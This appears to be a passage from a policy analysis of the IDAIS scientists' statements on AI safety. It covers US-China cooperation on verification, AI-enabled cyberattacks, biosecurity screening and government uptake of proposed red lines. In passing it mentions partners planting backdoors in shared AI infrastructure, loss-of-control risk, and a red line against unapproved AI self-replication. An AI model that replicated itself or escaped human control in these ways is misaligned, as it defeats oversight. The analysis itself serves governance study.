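| Verification methods | Each side trusts a method it helped to build | Inspectors learn about a data centre's hardware and security, or a partner hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
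| Shared protocols, such as safety frameworks and definitions of an AI incident | Common rules, mostly based on what both sides already know | States or companies shape the standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure, such as software and computing clusters | Lower costs and comparable results | A partner uses it to build more capable AI or plants a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Each side can build on the other's tests | Better ways to draw out a model's abilities also improve it, and hacking tests may expose national secrets |

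Bucknall and colleagues judged verification and protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than infrastructure and evaluations, though they did not advise against the latter two. Their historical examples show how rivals can cooperate while limiting what they reveal. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, which were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let others fly over their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI equivalent might confirm how much compute a developer used for a training run and disclose little else.

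Rivals cannot yet rely on any such method. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware verification of compute as a young field, and methods for proving that language models meet a specification as severely underdeveloped. They also assessed the risks of cooperation but not its benefits, so the areas they rank as safest for states to cooperate on may not be the ones where cooperation would help most.

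Their answer supports a weaker version of what the Venice statement called for. In the cyberattack example, China and the United States could agree on what a safety case must contain and develop ways to check it. But they would have much more reason to keep their best hacking tests to themselves, because a good test requires knowledge of real weaknesses and gives developers a goal to work toward.

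A wider group has since taken a similar position in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. Casper and Mindermann (2026) were among its lead writers, and its more than 100 contributors came from 13 countries and included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei. The *Singapore Consensus* describes research on managing AI's risks as often a mutual interest, at least outside sensitive intellectual property, and suggests cooperating on certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations. It is not independent confirmation, because it cites Bucknall and colleagues for the point, Mindermann worked on both documents, and all four IDAIS conveners sat on the steering committee. It does show that people inside competing companies were willing to put their names to the idea.

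### London's narrower aim

In the London statement, published by Tsinghua AIR, the scientists chose a threat that governments have a more obvious common interest in preventing. They argued that AI lets more people cause harm and increases the harm each can do, and that leading AI countries, particularly the United States and China, have a special responsibility to coordinate. States could do so without giving up their own hacking capabilities or agreeing on who should lead in AI. The drawback is that the statement leaves aside attacks by states and mentions loss of control only as a later danger.

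For cyberattacks, the signatories wanted governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that trigger testing before release, and a delay where warranted. A legal compact would set these rules, because the signatories did not want to rely on voluntary commitments alone. Ten days before the meeting, Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws, as *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts. That decision doesn't oblige a competitor with an equally capable model to do the same.

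Vetted defenders would get early access to such models so they could repair flaws before attackers found them. Developers would check the identity of anyone using the most capable ones. But open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, according to Casper and Mindermann, so defenders may have less than a year before anyone can download a similar model. The London signatories therefore considered delays especially important for open-weight models, which a developer cannot recall.

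On biology, the signatories reported that in two years frontier AI systems had gone from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at answering open-ended questions, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems in experiments. By mid-2025, AI could also help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. The signatories wanted developers to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of the training data for open-weight models. They also asked governments to coordinate on requiring companies that make DNA for customers to check whether an order could help someone build a dangerous pathogen.

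Screening fits the public-good argument well. If suppliers in one country turn a buyer away, the buyer can try suppliers in another, so each country's rules are much less effective if others have none. The argument applies less to London's call to protect hospitals, water supplies and power grids, because the country that pays for better security gets most of the benefit and has good reason to act without waiting for an agreement.

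### What has happened to the forecast?

The London signatories' one-year forecast runs until April 2027. Attacks with AI agents have increased since they made it. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reported that attackers using AI agents succeeded in four of the first five confirmed cases in Switzerland. Two of the four victims ran critical infrastructure. Nobody reported major disruption, and the attackers remain unknown.

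American agencies have given a similar account. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has responded to "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. CISA gave no count and did not separate attempts from successful break-ins.

Much of the FBI's warning concerns ARTEX, a security-testing tool released openly in July. It disappeared from GitHub, a site for sharing code, on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies kept spreading. A count of publicly exposed ARTEX control panels up to 24 November found 8,427, of which 7,596 first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers, so the total is not a count of attackers, but the continued spread supports the signatories' point that an open release is very hard to undo.

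The evidence is much weaker for the stronger part of the forecast, that people with minimal capacity would gain state-level capabilities. According to Martin, the NCSC found that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. CISA likewise described a change in speed and scale, not technique. In the documented campaigns, people still chose the targets. The best-documented attackers were not amateurs. Microsoft attributed one campaign to a group aligned with the Chinese state, whose agents tried to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several cases the group gained privileged access in under three hours.

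Cases like that one also complicate London's plan, which relies on the United States and China cooperating against attackers who work for neither.

The signatories did not define "state-level", so people could reasonably disagree about whether the forecast has come true. If attacking thousands of organisations at once counts, small groups may already be close. If it means finding new flaws and shutting down a power grid, there is no public case of non-state actors with minimal capacity doing it. British officials expect serious attacks somewhat later. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, and EconoTimes' *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the agency considers ransomware attacks of this kind "highly likely" before 2028. But the British officials were predicting attacks in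 Britain, while the London signatories predicted when attackers would gain the capability.

The attacks so far support London's advice on basic defences more than its access controls. Many attackers use cheap open models or buy access from illegal resellers, and the NCSC believes ordinary good security could prevent nearly everything it has seen. Access controls are meant for more capable models, such as the two that solved the British hacking range. This autumn's attacks provide little evidence about whether the controls would work.

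## Have the statements influenced governments?

There is little evidence that the IDAIS statements have changed government policy, and most of it comes from people who organised, hosted or convened the dialogues. ITU, a UN agency, says the statements have informed official negotiations, but its source doesn't establish this. The best-documented influence is on a civil-society campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines.

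China and the United States have moved towards some of what the scientists asked for, though both had other reasons to do so. In 2026 Xi Jinping warned publicly about loss of control, and the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI risks. Neither has adopted the scientists' main demands. The European Union has the binding rules closest to those demands, but it settled most of the rules before the Beijing and Venice meetings.

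### Claims by the people involved

After the Beijing dialogue, FAR.AI reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement. It didn't name the officials or say that they had agreed to do anything. FAR.AI was the parent organisation of the host, and the officials' enthusiasm may have been politeness towards the visiting Turing Award winners.

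Ya-Qin Zhang made a stronger claim six months later. FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* quotes him as saying that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a reference in formulating policies and regulations. Zhang works in Beijing and may know of discussions closed to outsiders. But he is one of the four conveners, he named no policy or regulation, and the older of the two statements then in use was less than a year old.

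In Noema, Nathan Gardels described the Venice statement as the "first-ever consensus" among leading Eastern and Western scientists on regulating AI as a global public good. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the meeting. The Ditchley signatories had already called AI safety a global public good a year earlier. His praise is for agreement among scientists and doesn't address whether the statement influenced governments.

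### An official citation, and what it rests on

ITU, which is outside the dialogues, cited the Ditchley and Beijing statements in its 2025 governance report as examples of unofficial texts that had "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations".

ITU cites Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, for this claim. Saad Siddiqui, the first author, worked at SAIF. The paper compares 44 American and Chinese policy and company documents to find subjects the two countries might agree on. The researchers deliberately excluded international declarations, so the comparison could not measure what IDAIS had changed. In their account of recent diplomacy, they write that unofficial talks had "further advanced" cooperation. They also mention the official US-China talks of 2024 and an agreement to keep AI from controlling nuclear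 weapons, but attribute neither to IDAIS. ITU's claim therefore adds very little to what the organisers had already said.

IDAIS may also influence governments through the people who sign its statements. Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Yi Zeng, who have each signed at least one, are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, compiled this memo to show China's willingness to cooperate. A Chinese official has confirmed that the safety institute's founders had government support. Around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Yao and Geoffrey Hinton also met Chen Jining, one of the 24 members of the Communist Party's Politburo. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised risks such as loss of control in his meetings with officials, but notes that the official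 summaries don't specify which risks they discussed. These scientists clearly have access to the government, but it is much harder to tell whether they have changed its views. They were also prominent enough to get such meetings without IDAIS.

### Red lines at the United Nations

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is an appeal to governments to agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign's website, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, lists the IDAIS Beijing statement as a precedent. Its sample red line on self-replication includes the same exception for explicit human approval as the Beijing statement. All four IDAIS conveners signed the call, along with more than 300 other prominent people.

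Two nonprofits run the campaign, so this is influence on other advocates, but they have also taken the idea to officials. They report contact with diplomats from more than 20 countries and six workshops in six months. They had also hoped that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance would set out clear red lines when it met in Geneva in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that some participants in a policy forum later that month found the Geneva discussion abstract. The campaign's deadline is now less than four weeks away.

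### Xi Jinping on loss of control

On 17 July 2026, Xi told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The Venice signatories had asked for something similar, but this shows only a possible link to IDAIS.

Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Her comments appear in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert reactions from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. She doubts that China's leaders mean the same thing by "control" as AI safety researchers do. In Chinese policy, the word can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech suggested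 a broad meaning that includes preserving human judgement. But Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which may indicate concern about flaws in the models themselves.

In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group offers a commercial explanation. Lu argues that Chinese models are approaching the frontier and that Beijing wants foreign markets to see that it shares their concerns. Lu cites the signatories of the Global Call as an example of the audience Beijing has in mind. If Lu is right, IDAIS may have had some indirect influence through the Global Call, which built on its work.

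China had also taken similar positions before IDAIS published anything. According to MIRI, its ambassador told the UN Security Council in July 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". By 20 October 2023, eleven days before the Ditchley statement came out, China's foreign ministry had backed discussions at the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

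### The US-China talks

The first official US-China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024, two months after the Beijing dialogue. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift export controls. There was no visible sign in Geneva that the scientists had given the two governments a common agenda.

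Official talks then stopped for two years. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that the governments agreed to start a new dialogue when Donald Trump visited China in May 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the dialogue would focus on keeping AI models away from non-state actors, according to Semafor. The London signatories had called for US-China coordination against the same threat less than a month earlier.

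The timing suggests that the statement influenced the governments, but another explanation is also plausible. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* raises the possibility that the talks were a response to the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos may well have influenced the London statement too, so the scientists and the governments could have reached the same conclusion because they were worried about the same model.

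When Xi visited the White House in September, the US and China agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for discussing AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. In November Bessent said the talks would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). IDAIS has called for both incident reporting and checks before release, but these are fairly obvious subjects for such talks, so its influence on them is only a possibility.

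Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). He also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent described a more specific agreement, reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). IDAIS probably had little influence on that agreement, because none of the five Beijing red lines covers military decisions and Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

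### How much of the programme is law?

| IDAIS demand | United States (federal) | China | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register frontier models | No duty to register | An algorithm registry that is older than IDAIS | Developers must notify the European Commission of models with "systemic risk" |
| Test and audit them | Voluntary access and evaluation agreements | Modest duties for foundation models, plus voluntary company commitments | Developers must evaluate these models, and the Commission can do so too |
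| Approve a safety case before release | No mandatory licensing or preclearance | Licences for certain systems, with an emphasis on applications | Developers must assess and reduce risks, but don't need prior approval |
| Spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | No | No | No |

The American position comes from an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026. As Tanner and colleagues explain, officials decide in a classified process which models are "covered frontier models", and developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order does not directly mention testing. A separate federal centre has agreements to evaluate models from five leading developers before deployment, but it is unclear whether the two arrangements will be linked. Some states, such as California, have their own binding rules.

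China's rules may become stricter. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects more testing before release and tighter limits on what companies can publish, DigiChina reports.

The EU's rules for the most capable models come from its AI Act. Negotiators settled the Act's main terms in December 2023, so of the five IDAIS statements only Ditchley could have influenced them. The EU has since delayed the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI in hiring, by 16 months, but these are separate from its rules for frontier models. IDAIS was set up mainly to bridge the gap between China and the West, yet the closest match to its programme is in the EU, where few frontier developers are based.

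Companies moved faster than governments, at least in what they promised. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 developers promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. One was Zhipu AI, whose chief executive had signed the Beijing statement two months earlier. The statement may have had some influence, though Western companies were already working on similar thresholds. Only six of the 16 had fully kept their promises by the February 2025 deadline, according to a civil-society tracker cited by ITU.

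The demand for spending on safety research has had the least success. China's 2025 action plan on AI governance calls for more of it but gives no figure. Even the Venice statement's target differs between versions. Noema printed a target of a third of AI research and development for the proposed international funds, while the version on IDAIS's site has "a significant fraction".

There is also no international body of the kind the scientists wanted. Bengio co-chairs the UN's new 40-member scientific panel, but it deliberately makes no policy recommendations. The UN's Global Dialogue includes all 193 member states but has a mandate for only one more meeting. Twenty-nine countries have signed an agreement to establish China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Schaefer sees it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies, whereas the Beijing signatories wanted an audit that would also apply to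 the United States.

### Why hold such dialogues?

Guest and colleagues expected most of a dialogue's influence to come from participants talking privately to their own organisations. If so, much of what IDAIS has achieved would leave no public trace. The thin record would then not prove failure, but claims of success would be almost impossible to check.

Each country may neglect safety because it believes the other won't reciprocate, so public joint statements also serve to show that experts on both sides are worried. That message has not fully reached the US government. The Center for American Progress (2026), a think tank, quotes Bessent as saying in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A general pause is more than IDAIS has asked for, but joint statements are supposed to weaken this kind of reasoning.

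Dialogues can also help people agree on what terms mean. Some AI safety terms have different nuances in English and Chinese, and it is unclear what Xi meant by "loss of control." A shared glossary seems to have helped the United States and China cooperate on nuclear security.

Finally, scientists can prepare proposals while governments aren't talking. During the two-year gap in official talks, IDAIS met in Venice, Shanghai and London. A small poll offers some support for London's choice of subject. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues to rate 12 topics for government talks. Biological and chemical threats and risks from non-state actors were among the highest rated for feasibility and value combined. But the former officials thought only two topics had a better than even chance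 of productive talks: nuclear risk and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The dialogue participants were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found the respondents through his own contacts and referrals, so the results are only a rough guide. He also cites a count of 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, so even if officials did borrow an idea from one of them, it may not have been IDAIS.

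### The Pugwash precedent

Noema credits the Pugwash Conferences with helping to bring about several arms-control agreements, including the partial ban on nuclear tests, the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the US-Soviet limits on missile defences, and the bans on chemical and biological weapons. The conferences won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995.

The historians whom Guest and colleagues cite support a more modest account of how Pugwash worked. Kraft and Sachse describe a busy social programme that gave scientists from both blocs more chances to talk informally. Rubinson records that visa problems kept some people away and that several figures lost influence at home because of their involvement. The scientists' contribution to the treaties is also difficult to separate from other events. Governments signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, which had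 given them a strong reason to act. Mythos may have given governments a similar but weaker reason to act in 2026.

The test ban came six years after the first Pugwash meeting, and IDAIS is three years old. By that standard it is too early to call IDAIS a failure, although AI is changing much faster than nuclear weapons did.

A clearer example of influence is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on precautions for genetic engineering. The US National Institutes of Health adopted recommendations from their summary statement. It could make scientists comply because it funded much of the research, but no agency has similar power over the companies that build frontier AI.

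### Could the dialogues do harm?

Guest and colleagues named three ways AI safety dialogues could backfire. SAIF's co-founder Fynn Heide co-wrote the paper, so the organisers knew about these risks from the start.

Talking about how dangerous AI could become may make people want to build it first. The authors had repeatedly seen this reaction among people in policy and research, so they advised facilitators to keep the discussion on safety and away from military uses. The London statement focuses on cyberattacks, which is close to a military topic, although it concerns attackers whom both governments want to stop.

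Participants may lose influence at home if others see them as helping a rival or conducting foreign policy without permission. IDAIS has invited people from third countries, which makes this less likely. But most other countries with leading AI experts are American allies, so inviting their experts can make a meeting look biased against China.

Researchers may also reveal how to build more capable systems. The published statements contain nothing that would help anyone build them, but the private sessions are a greater risk. Organisers can reduce that risk by banning technical details and choosing participants who will respect the ban.

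Another objection to this kind of selection is that IDAIS gets consensus by inviting people who already agree. The paper recommends including people with diverse views of the other countries involved, but it also recommends participants who are keen to improve AI safety and will engage constructively. That is sensible for a working meeting, though it makes the statements poor evidence of what AI scientists in general believe. The statements do show that some prominent Chinese and Western scientists can agree on detailed proposals, which is useful for a government to know before it starts negotiating.

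The signatories cannot commit their states to anything, but official promises are not always reliable either. Kimmel recalls that a 2015 US-China agreement against commercial cyber-theft was short-lived and unenforceable. During the 2023 spy balloon incident, the Chinese military did not connect a call from the US defence secretary on a line set up for crises. Participants in unofficial talks can at least work out how a promise could be checked.

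The hardest objection to answer is that the American and Chinese governments have diverged. Siddiqui and colleagues found at least moderate overlap between American and Chinese documents on every major risk except privacy, but they collected the documents in April 2024, before Trump returned to office and rescinded Biden's order on AI safety. Since then the United States has rejected global regulation and tightened its controls on chip exports. CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, sees convergence on the importance of safety, but it points to recent comments by leaders of AI laboratories in both countries, who don't set national policy.

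A better reply is that rivals can cooperate without agreeing on regulation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives the example of Boeing and Airbus, which compete for sales but share safety information. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* likewise argues against treating the official dialogue as an arms-control negotiation over limits on each side's models. This is a good defence of the government talks, but it is less help to IDAIS, which has called for binding limits in its statements.
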